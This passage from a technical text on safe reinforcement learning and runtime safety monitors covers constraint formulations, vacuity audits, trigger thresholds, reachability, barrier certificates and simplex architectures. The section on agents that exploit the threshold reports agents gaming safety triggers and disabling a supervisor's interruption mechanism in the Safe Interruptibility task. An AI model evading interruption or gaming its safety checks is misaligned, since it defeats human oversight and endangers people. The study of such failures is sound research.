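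$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le B,$$

where $E_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Because the cost is separate, the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes of travel time a breach is worth.

A conditional rule enters through the cost. With $a_t$ once more the braking demand, the vehicle's cost is

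$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_t < 15 \text{ and } a_t < 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A designer who thinks that braking at 4 m/s² is a smaller breach than coasting can set the cost to the shortfall, $5 - a_t$, instead of 1. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe learning, uses both kinds of cost: a fixed one for exceeding a speed limit, and one that grows as the agent rises above a height limit. In those tasks, crossing the threshold is itself the violation, whereas the vehicle incurs a cost only if it is inside 15 m and fails to brake hard enough.

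### What an average budget hides

Suppose the vehicle drives for 10,000 steps. The trigger condition is true on 100 of them, and the vehicle breaks the rule by failing to brake on 50 of those 100. Its average breach rate over all steps is 0.5%, which is within a budget of 1%. It could break the rule on all 100 steps and still meet the budget.

A learner is likely to use such an allowance, since compliance tends to reduce reward. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, includes a learner called PPOLag that adjusts the penalty for unsafe behavior as training proceeds. PPOLag stayed close to whatever limit the experimenters set and earned less reward under tighter limits.

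Averaging over runs causes a similar problem, because a policy can offset a few catastrophic runs with many safe ones (*SteinGate*, 2026). An alternative is to limit the probability that a run contains any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is not equivalent to limiting the average. If the expected number of violations per run is at most 0.01, then at most 1% of runs can contain a violation. The reverse is false. If one run in 100 contains 50 violations and the others contain none, the probability is 1% but the expected number is 0.5.

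A limit on the probability of a breach better suits a rule whose first breach may be fatal, but it still doesn't help when triggers are rare. If an obstacle appears on 1% of journeys and the vehicle fails to brake on half of those, 99.5% of its journeys contain no breach.

### Limiting the breach rate given activation

The usual violation rate, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, divides the number of violating steps by the number of all steps. The repair is to divide by the number of steps on which the rule applied. If $\delta$ is the highest breach rate the designer will tolerate, the requirement is

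$$\frac{E[\mathbf{1}(\text{trigger}) \cdot c]}{E[\mathbf{1}(\text{trigger})]} \le \delta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\text{trigger})$ is 1 when the trigger condition is true and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the denominator and moving everything to the left gives

$$E[\mathbf{1}(\text{trigger}) \cdot (c - \delta)] \le 0.$$

In the example, with $\delta$ at 1%, the left side is $0.01 \times (0.5 - 0.01) = 0.0049$. This is positive, so the policy fails. It would pass if it broke the rule on at most one of the 100 triggered steps.

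The rearranged form is useful because it is linear in how often each state and action occurs. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, which *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) calls the *occupation measure*. If the trigger condition and the cost depend only on the current state and action, the expectation is a sum over the set $T$ of triggered states:

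$$\sum_{s \in T} \sum_a \mu(s,a)\,(c(s,a) - \delta) \le 0.$$

Each frequency is multiplied by a fixed number. The reward is linear in the same frequencies, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the equivalent result for discounted returns. If the transition probabilities are known, the whole problem is therefore a linear program, and solvers can find its global optimum. Under the resulting policy, the agent in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\mu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')$.

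If the probabilities are unknown, the designer can replace the cost with $\mathbf{1}(\text{trigger}) \cdot (c - \delta)$, set the budget to zero and use any ordinary CMDP algorithm that accepts negative costs. Other fields use the same rearrangement. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), for example, writes requirements on a classifier's behaviour within each group of people as linear constraints. Minimising the conditional breach rate, rather than just capping it, makes the objective a ratio. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (2011) solves such problems with a fractional linear program over the same frequencies.

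The limit has a loophole because each triggered step on which the vehicle complies adds $\delta$ to the number of breaches allowed. With $\delta$ at 1%, 99 compliant steps offset one breach. A vehicle standing 5 m from a wall with its brakes on complies at every step, so it can offset later breaches by waiting there. Counting activations instead of steps makes this harder, as does counting only the steps in a fixed window after each activation. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such windows to measure violations after a change in conditions.

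In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) count violations per activation for robot arms in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops. One rule, for example, activates when the robot grasps an object, and it requires a stable grip until release. The researchers compared three ways of training the same robot-control model. Task success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%. The best-trained version committed 26% fewer violations than the worst, but it also activated the rules 26% less often. Violations per activation stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, so the apparent gain in safety came entirely from fewer activations.

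That figure stayed steady even though violations of the grip rule fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per activation and failures to get an object or liquid into its container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. A designer with several conditional rules should therefore set a separate limit for each. The choice of measure doesn't always matter, though, since Huang and colleagues got the same safety ranking of models from violations per activation as from the simpler share of runs with a violation.

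### Restricting the permitted actions

A hard rule tolerates no breaches. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses it as a cost that must stay at or below its limit at every step with probability 1. For the vehicle, this amounts to a set of permitted actions in each state:

$$A(s) = \begin{cases} \{a : a \ge 5\} & \text{if } d < 15 \\ \text{all actions} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

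The rule does not average over steps, so good behaviour at one step cannot offset a breach at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also contrasts step-wise constraints with cumulative budgets, although it allows some violations while the agent is exploring.

The permitted set is easy to write down here because the rule limits the action itself. If the rule instead required the next gap to be at least 2 m, the agent would have to predict how each action affects the gap. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method, in which a neural network learns from random behaviour how strongly each action changes the constrained quantity. The agent may then take only actions predicted to keep that quantity within the limit. It can still break the rule if a prediction is inaccurate.

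A hard rule can also be impossible to satisfy. The vehicle can always demand 5 m/s² from its brakes, but on ice it cannot decelerate that quickly. If the rule required that deceleration, the permitted set would be empty and the designer would have to specify what the vehicle should do instead. The hard form is better for the 15 m rule as worded, because the vehicle can always comply. The conditional breach rate suits rules about outcomes that the agent only partly controls.

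### Turning a budget into a per-step limit

Some requirements really are budgets, such as a limit on the total time spent close to other vehicles. Several 2026 papers convert a budget of this kind into a limit on each step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides what is left of the budget by the number of steps left:

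$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t},$$

where $C_t$ is the cost so far and $T$ the length of the run. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the agent has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit is 0.04. If it has used nothing, the limit is 0.2. No step can use more than an equal share of the remainder, so the total stays within the budget as long as a permitted action always exists. A further factor lowers the limit in dense or changing traffic, and a filter replaces any action whose cost is above the limit.

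In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The runs were short and used few random seeds. The experiment compared the filter only with the same policy without a filter, so it doesn't show that converting a budget works better than using a fixed limit, which is the method's main claimed advantage.

The conversion also gives odd results when the cost is either 0 or 1. If the budget is 10 breaches in 100 steps and the vehicle uses none of it, the limit stays below 1 and forbids every breach until ten steps remain. The limit then reaches 1, and the vehicle may ignore obstacles until the end. A graded cost, such as the proximity cost in these experiments, reduces the problem. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) also allows dividing by the expected future exposure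 to risk instead of the remaining steps. For a conditional rule, a natural divisor would be the number of activations still to come.

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) look further ahead, permitting an action only if the lowest expected future cost that can follow it fits within the remaining budget. The idea of tracking the remaining budget is older, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) traces it to a 2022 method called Sauté RL. Simply subtracting each cost from the budget works if every action has a certain outcome, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose an action carries a 10% risk of ten unavoidable breaches. Its expected cost is 1, so it fits a budget of 1. If the bad outcome occurs, the agent faces ten breaches with a budget of 1, and no action is permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different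 quantity in random environments.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A vehicle that never comes within 15 m of anything satisfies every version of the rule. Its cost is zero, its conditional constraint becomes $0 \le 0$, and the rule never restricts its actions. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, which means the rule is satisfied because its trigger condition never became true.

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long known this problem as *antecedent failure*. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged. A model with no requests satisfies this rule, even if the requests are missing only because of a modelling error.

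People trained in logic can accidentally write a rule that is always satisfied. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked such people to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed will, at some time in the first 30 seconds, go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One answer was that at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every car satisfies this, even a parked one. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" is false at that moment and the rule is satisfied. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, which includes the required 20.

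A learned policy can produce the same result through incompetence. *SafeStage* (Huang et al., 2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, warns that a policy can achieve a low violation rate by rarely acting or by failing before the dangerous part of the task. It therefore reports *coverage*, the share of the rules activated in reference demonstrations that the policy also activates. If coverage is low, the safety figures cover only a small part of the task.

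### Auditing a policy for vacuity

Coverage shows whether a rule was activated, but not why. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, developed an audit for that question. Its running example is FrozenLake, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Bacchiani marked two kinds of square, "act" and "reset", and used the specification

$$F\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{hole} \;\wedge\; G(\text{act} \Rightarrow F\,\text{reset}).$$

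The agent must eventually reach the goal, never enter a hole and, if it ever visits act, visit reset at that point or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through act and later through reset, while the other avoids act. Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward, so an ordinary evaluation cannot distinguish them.

The audit checks whether a run would still satisfy the specification if reset were impossible. The last clause would then amount to "never visit act". The path that avoids act still passes, so the reset requirement had no effect on it, but the path through act fails, so the requirement mattered there. For the vehicle, the equivalent is to suppose that braking at 5 m/s² is impossible. The rule then becomes "never come within 15 m", and a compliant run that still passes contains no evidence about braking.

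The *vacuity score* is the share of satisfying runs in which the clause had no effect:

$$V = 1 - \Pr(\text{the clause mattered} \mid \text{the specification was satisfied}).$$

If the vehicle complied in 100 runs and came within 15 m in 30 of them, its score is 0.7. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the specification. A high score may also result from the environment, so Bacchiani calculates the lowest score that any sufficiently compliant policy could achieve there. Bacchiani also compares each policy with others that have about the same reward and satisfaction rate.

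In FrozenLake the lowest possible score was 0, so an agent never had to avoid act. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a single reward at the end for satisfying the specification, and *shaping*, which adds rewards for progress towards satisfying it. Agents with the single end reward scored 0.237 higher on average than comparable agents, which means this reward made them more likely to satisfy the specification vacuously. Shaped agents scored 0.165 lower, and the task reward made no clear difference. Bacchiani tested only one small grid, but repeated the experiment with different reward sizes and learning settings, and with a second learning algorithm.

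The other benchmarks gave different results, which Bacchiani sorts into six regimes.

| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in vacuity, and the training reward explains the difference | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role whatever the training reward | Taxi: every policy avoided the maintenance trigger |
| Attenuation | Policies differ in vacuity, but the training reward does not explain it | OfficeWorld: each of two clauses was vacuous in about half the runs |
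| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The task reward favours breaking the specification | Safe Interruptibility: 47 of 50 agents with only the task reward broke it |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some training rewards do not reliably lead to it | A 9×9 grid with bombs: shaping succeeded in 28 of 28 runs, the other rewards in none |
| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining is not a valid test | Most clauses in 173 published specifications |

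Invariance can also mean that the clause is always active. In a version of Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, agents trained on the specification had to switch the valve, so the rules about switching had a vacuity score of 0.

To find out whether a clause influenced training, many researchers would first try weakening it, retraining the agent and comparing the policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be uninformative, a problem known as the ablation hazard. Suppose a vehicle earns its reward for reaching its destination while obeying the 15 m rule, and the weakened version drops the rule. A policy that always arrives and always obeys the rule earns the full reward under both versions. If retraining produces a different policy, the learner may only have settled on another of several equally good solutions, and getting the same policy doesn't rule out that the clause influenced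 the original training.

The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the stronger specification with certainty and that the reward depends only on satisfaction. Many weakened formulas are useless for a simpler reason, such as being identical to the formula produced by weakening a different part. Bacchiani checked 4,526 parts of the 173 published specifications for such defects, and 631 passed.

A valid test needs goals that no policy can satisfy together. Bacchiani trained one group of FrozenLake agents to visit act and another to avoid it, with equal task reward available to both. All 50 agents in each group learned their own goal, and the squares they visited differed far more than chance would explain. Specifications can therefore measurably influence training. The audit's grids are small enough for exact calculation, but a realistic system would need estimates from sampled runs.

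### Agents that exploit the threshold

A high vacuity score can mean that the agent is doing what the designer wanted, as when a vehicle stays 30 m from every obstacle or a grid operator never lets a line approach its limit. The concern is that the agent cannot always avoid activating the constraint. If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a vehicle that has always kept its distance, the vehicle needs a response it has never practised.

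Avoiding the trigger condition defeats the rule if the agent remains in danger. Suppose the vehicle follows a lorry at 20 m/s with a gap of 15.1 m. The rule never applies, but stopping from that speed takes 40 m, so if the lorry hits something and stops dead, the vehicle will hit the lorry. Any reward for following closely would push a learner towards this gap, because the penalty starts only at 15 m. The planner of Szmuk and colleagues similarly held its rocket at exactly the threshold speed, but this was harmless because that speed was safe.

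There seems to be no documented case of a learning agent staying just outside a safety trigger, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the usual measures (total cost, violation rate and worst violation) would all be zero for the vehicle at 15.1 m. A histogram of its gaps would show a cluster just above 15 m.

The nearest evidence comes from the driving experiments with the per-step limit. Tomashevskiy reports that collisions fell, but the minimum distance to other vehicles also shrank, from 25.4 to 19.8 in a merging task and from 6.4 to 4.1 at an intersection. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the filter is selective and not overcautious. The policy was never retrained with the filter in place, so the shorter distances aren't evidence of learned exploitation.

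An agent can also change the sensor reading without reducing the hazard. For example, a vehicle can steer slightly so that the obstacle leaves its sensor's view, which makes the trigger condition false while the gap keeps closing. The closest documented case is Safe Interruptibility, a small grid world in which a supervisor's mechanism may stop the agent on its way to the goal and a button disables that mechanism. Of the 50 agents that Bacchiani trained on the task reward alone, 47 pressed the button. The designers built the task to invite this, so the result is weak evidence of how often a practical system would do the same. When the training reward came from a specification that explicitly forbade pressing the button, no agent pressed it.

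## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

A designer must choose which quantity to monitor and the value at which to act. Both choices depend on the recoverable set, the states from which the response still works. For example, a rule that acts only when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 15 m does not protect a vehicle following a lorry at 20 m/s with a gap of 15.1 m, because the rule ignores speed.

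### The recoverable set

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define this set for a backup controller that takes over in state $x$. Let $C$ be the safe set and $\varphi_t(x)$ the state $t$ seconds after the takeover. Let $S_0$ be a part of the safe set that the system never leaves under the backup controller. If the recovery may take a time $T$, the recoverable set is

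$$R = \{x \in C : \varphi_t(x) \in C \text{ for all } t \in [0,T], \text{ and } \varphi_T(x) \in S_0\}.$$

For the vehicle, $S_0$ is a standstill with some gap left. Without this last condition, the definition would include states that are safe only for the next $T$ seconds. Suppose $T$ is 1 second and the vehicle starts braking at 14 m/s, 19 m from the obstacle. After that second it is still 7.5 m away, but it then hits the obstacle at 2.4 m/s.

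The set of states from which a system can recover depends on how it can respond. A vehicle that can steer round an obstacle as well as brake can recover from closer in than one that can only brake. The largest possible set is the *viability kernel*, which contains every state from which some sequence of permitted actions keeps the system safe for ever. A threshold taken from the viability kernel is unsafe if the real backup controller performs worse than the best possible one.

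The design rule is that the trigger condition must become true while the state is still in the recoverable set. A monitor that checks at intervals must therefore act if the state could leave the set before the next check. (Slow sensors and brakes need a further allowance, which a later section calculates.)

### The threshold for the vehicle

At a braking rate $b$, the stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, because the vehicle takes $v/b$ seconds to stop at an average speed of $v/2$. It can recover only if the gap is larger than this, which at 10 m/s means larger than 10 m. If the sensor may read up to 0.5 m too long, the vehicle has to act at a reading of 10.5 m. The trigger condition becomes

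$$d < \frac{v^2}{2b} + 0.5.$$

| Speed | Stopping distance | Threshold with 0.5 m for sensor error | Result of braking at a fixed 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.0 m | stops 12.5 m short |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10.5 m | stops 5 m short |
| 14 m/s | 19.6 m | 20.1 m | hits at 6.8 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40.5 m | hits at 15.8 m/s |

The fixed threshold fails at any speed above $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 15}$, or about 12.2 m/s. Raising it to 40.5 m would protect the vehicle at 20 m/s, but a vehicle driving through a car park at 5 m/s would then brake for everything within 40 m. The threshold therefore has to depend on speed.

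The braking rate needed to stop in time, $v^2/2d$, is a better quantity to monitor than the gap or the time to collision. At the edge of the recoverable set it equals 5 m/s² whatever the speed, so one fixed threshold is enough. For the vehicle behind the lorry, the required rate would be 13.2 m/s² if the lorry stopped instantly, far more than the brakes can deliver. Time to collision, $d/v$, would need a threshold that varies with speed, as the gap does, because its value at the edge is $v/2b$, which is 1 second at 10 m/s and 2 seconds at 20 m/s.

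### Working back from a limit to a setpoint

The 0.5 m for sensor error should come from a calculation, and nuclear and process engineers have a standard method for it. They start from the safety limit, such as the highest pressure that a vessel may reach. They then analyse the worst accident the device has to handle to find the *analytical limit*, which is the latest value at which a trip would still keep the process within the safety limit. The analytical limit is below the safety limit because the pressure keeps rising after the trip. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, the safety limit is a gap of zero and the analytical limit is 10 m.

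The setpoint has to lie further out, because the instrument may be wrong. Engineers list the sources of error, such as imperfect calibration, drift since the last calibration and changes in temperature. If the errors are random and independent, they rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction at once, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With a calibration error of 0.3 m and a drift of 0.4 m, the total is

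$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5 \text{ m},$$

where simple addition would give 0.7 m. If each figure covers 95% of the errors of its kind and the errors follow a normal distribution, the total also covers 95%. The sensor would then read more than 0.5 m too long about 2.5% of the time.

An error that always has the same sign counts in full. If the sensor sits 0.2 m behind the front bumper, every reading is 0.2 m too long, so the designer has to add 0.2 m to the setpoint, which brings it to 10.7 m at 10 m/s.

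The stopping distance grows by $v/b$ metres for each extra metre per second, so at 10 m/s a speed error of 0.1 m/s changes it by 0.2 m. Including this error raises the random part from 0.5 m to 0.54 m. The road surface has a much larger effect. If rain reduces the braking rate to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop. The designer should calculate the analytical limit for the worst surface on which the vehicle may drive, because the effect of the surface is not an instrument error.

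Periodic tests check whether the assumptions behind the setpoint still hold. Suppose the setpoint is 10.5 m and technicians find that the device trips at 10.2 m. It has drifted by 0.3 m, within the 0.4 m allowed. If it trips at 10.0 m, it has drifted further than the calculation assumed, and the technicians must treat it as faulty. The dividing line, here 10.1 m, is called the *allowable value*.

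A setpoint can also be too cautious. Adding margin moves it closer to normal operating values, which makes needless trips more likely, like the one that interrupted Fermi's reactor experiment in 1942.

### When no formula exists

A one-line formula gives the vehicle's stopping distance because the vehicle moves in a straight line and brakes at a constant rate. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers find the boundary in one of four ways.

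| Method | What the designer needs | What guarantee results |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, limits on the actions and bounds on disturbances | Safety under every disturbance within the bounds |
| Barrier certificate | The same equations, a fixed backup controller and a function that passes a proof | Safety if the model is right, often with a boundary that is too cautious |
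| Simulating the backup controller at run time | A fast, accurate simulator and a final state that is safe indefinitely | Safety if the simulator is right, even if the backup controller is faulty |
| Learned estimate of risk | Recorded outcomes, including violations or near misses | No proof, only an error rate measured in tests |

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can reach. The Hamilton-Jacobi version works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the controller cannot avoid them. The remaining states form the viability kernel, accurate to the resolution of the calculation. A monitor that uses the kernel can leave the primary controller alone until the state reaches the kernel's edge, then apply the best available action.

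The calculation usually runs on a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, the vehicle's gap and speed give 10,000 grid points. Kim and colleagues calculated the kernel for a simulated robot with two position and two velocity variables, which would take 100 million points at that resolution. An aircraft model with 16 variables would take $10^{32}$ points.

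A cheaper approach is to calculate forwards from the current state only. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, did this for a spacecraft that must keep its line of sight within a fixed angle of a target direction. Before the flight, they find a small set of states in which the backup controller provably keeps the spacecraft. At each update, the monitor then takes three steps:

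1. It calculates a box that contains every state the spacecraft could reach in a short time under the operator's command, given the possible disturbances.
2. It calculates a series of further boxes for what would happen if the backup controller took over at that point.
3. It passes on the operator's command if all the backup boxes respect the angle limit and the last one lies inside the small set. Otherwise it applies the backup command.

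The boxes are larger than the true sets, so any mistake the monitor makes is an unnecessary intervention. For example, if a vehicle's braking rate is known only to be between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², its stopping distance from 10 m/s is between 9.1 and 11.1 m, and the monitor has to use 11.1 m. On a test platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where a person gave commands with a joystick, each check took about 1 millisecond and the controller updated about ten times a second. The guarantee holds only while the disturbances stay within their assumed bounds.

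### Regions that change with the context

A third option is to do the heavy calculation in advance for many conditions and choose among the results at run time. If the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road, 3 on a wet one and 1 on ice, its stopping distances from 10 m/s are 10, 16.7 and 50 m. A single threshold for all conditions would have to be 50 m, but a vehicle that can rule out ice could use 16.7 m, even if it can't tell dry from wet.

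Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Which position and heading errors are safe depends on how sharply the path bends. For each narrow range of curvature, their program divides the possible errors into cells and keeps a cell if the backup controller can bring the robot back from everywhere in it without straying more than 1 m from the path. The kept cells form the safe region for that range. At run time, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and intersects the safe regions for all the ranges the curvature might fall in. It switches to a backup controller when the predicted state is outside this intersection for every available backup.

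The advance calculation took about 100 minutes for each backup controller on a laptop. The run-time check averaged 0.028 ms over 81,749 decisions, with a worst case of 4.13 ms, so even the slowest check used a small part of the 50 ms control period. The worst case is almost 150 times the average, and the team has not yet explained the difference.

The monitor first predicted the robot's state one control period ahead, which is enough in theory. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, each with a steering fault, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. With the same one-step prediction, the physical robot strayed 5.4 to 11.4 m.

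| Prediction on the physical robot | Largest deviation across the test settings |
|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 11.44 m |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 2.31 m |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 1.11 m |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

The proof left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues compensated by making the system predict further ahead until the violations stopped, so the safety of the physical robot rests on testing rather than the proof. Predicting 12 periods ahead, the system then supervised a neural network in three runs on an urban test track. The team excluded activations at the start and end of each run. Otherwise, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path.

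The curvature estimate is another weak point. Averaging over many waypoints filters out noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, so the monitor uses a region that is too large. The equivalent mistake for the vehicle is treating a wet road as dry.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* describes the boundary with a single function $h$ of the state. The function must be negative in every unsafe state, and while the backup controller is in charge it must satisfy

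$$\dot{h} \ge -\sigma(h),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is its rate of change and $\sigma$ an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. So $h$ may fall while it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing as it approaches zero. If the backup controller takes over while $h$ is positive, the system never becomes unsafe.

The spare distance, $h = d - v^2/2b$, is a suitable function for the vehicle. When the vehicle brakes at the rate $b$, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at $v$ metres per second, so the spare distance stays constant and satisfies the condition.

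The certificate proves that the backup controller is safe, but a monitor also has to decide when to hand over. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching condition from the certificate itself. Their system, BC-Simplex, predicts what $h$ will be at the end of the next control period, of length $\eta$, if the primary controller's proposed command goes through:

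$$\hat{h} = h + \dot{h}\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot{h}\,\eta^2 + \dots$$

BC-Simplex computes $\hat{h}$, a Taylor series cut off after a few terms. It then subtracts $\lambda$, an upper bound on the error caused by the missing terms, and switches to the backup controller if $\hat{h} - \lambda \le 0$.

Suppose the vehicle's control period is 0.1 seconds and its speed is 10 m/s. If the driving software proposes to coast, the vehicle will lose 1 m of spare distance in that period, so the monitor switches at a gap of 11 m. If the software proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the gap will shrink by 1.01 m and the stopping distance will grow by 0.404 m, so the monitor switches at 11.41 m. If the software is already braking at 5 m/s², the monitor has no reason to intervene even at 10.1 m. The trigger condition thus depends on the proposed action as well as the state. (The series is exact in these cases,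 so $\lambda$ is zero.)

BC-Simplex's error bound is valid only within the range of states for which the engineers calculated it, so the monitor also switches if any variable could leave that range during the next period. The published proof assumes that the predicted value of $h$ at the end of the period is the lowest in that period. This is true if $h$ falls steadily, as it does for the vehicle, but the check could miss a brief dip in the middle of a period.

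Damare and colleagues tested BC-Simplex on a microgrid, a small local power network, in an industrial simulator. The voltage of a solar installation had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, which gives an upper limit of 0.4944 kV. They used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, BC-Simplex switched at 0.4921 kV on average, about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. That is close to ideal. The 0.46% margin was several times larger than the voltage mismatch between the mathematical model and the simulator, which was at most 0.08% in that configuration.

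Finding the function is the hard part. The method that Damare and colleagues used for the microgrid requires polynomial equations, and the resulting certificates had 41 to 92 terms for networks with one to three power sources. They also implemented a method that trains a neural network to act as the certificate. A solver checks whether the neural network satisfies the conditions everywhere and, if it does not, returns a counterexample for further training.

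### Simulating the backup controller at run time

BC-Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that does not require this verification. The primary controller proposes its next command, and the backup controller adds commands that should then bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the result is safe, the monitor stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If the result is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

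Suppose the vehicle is 10.6 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and the software proposes to coast for another 0.1 seconds. In the simulation, the vehicle coasts until it is 9.6 m away, brakes, and hits the obstacle. The monitor rejects the proposal and follows the stored plan, which starts braking now and stops the vehicle 0.6 m short.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. The proof requires an accurate model and a correct monitor, but neither controller has to be correct. The monitor has to establish that the end of each plan is safe indefinitely. A plan that ends with the car stopped meets this requirement. For aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues required each plan to end with every aircraft flying nearly level and the distance between every pair having grown for several seconds.

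Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated F-16 fighters whose direct routes crossed at the centre of a circle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, which they adapted to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, closer than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With the monitor set to 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the monitored version caused smaller detours because it let the aircraft pass at 1,600 feet, while the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft, with 240 variables between them, also crossed safely, staying at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

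These results depend on a simulator that matches the simulated world exactly. If disturbances are possible, the monitor has to check a set of outcomes for each plan. This took only about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear equations, but Mehmood and colleagues say it is currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. Speed is a concern even without disturbances. Their program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code or parallel processors would help.

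Simulation can also make the trigger too cautious in a way that a better model would not fix. A vehicle halfway over a level crossing should keep going, because stopping would leave it on the tracks. But a monitor that checks whether the backup controller could take over in the next instant would make it brake. The *gatekeeper* method, reviewed by Kim and colleagues, instead searches for any later moment when the backup controller could safely take over. If the vehicle can clear the tracks and then stop, gatekeeper lets it continue. The vehicle has no tested escape until it has cleared the tracks, so the prediction of what the primary controller will do must be right.

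### Learned estimates of risk

Without a usable model, a designer can estimate the boundary from experience. A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the probability that an action leads to a later violation, and the monitor intervenes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To train one, the designer needs records of what happened after many actions, including some that led to violations. (The section on training explains how an agent learns such a function.)

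The threshold should depend on how bad a missed violation is compared with an unnecessary intervention. If intervening always prevents the violation, it is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds the harm of intervening divided by the harm of the violation. For example, if a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake when the estimated risk exceeds 0.1%. This works only if the critic's estimates are accurate at such low probabilities, where it has seen few examples.

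Testing can show that a critic is good enough for some purposes. If it handles 300 independent dangerous situations without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million situations without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the test. The neural barrier certificates that Damare and colleagues implemented avoid this problem because a solver checks the learned function everywhere, but this again requires a model.

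### Altering the action or switching controllers

With all the triggers so far, the primary controller has full control until the backup takes over. A *control barrier function* instead applies at all times. It uses the same kind of function $h$ as a barrier certificate and imposes the condition on the primary controller's action. At each step, an optimiser finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so the proposed action is changed only if it violates the condition.

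For the vehicle, let $\sigma(h) = \gamma h$. At acceleration $a$, the spare distance changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/b)$, so the condition becomes

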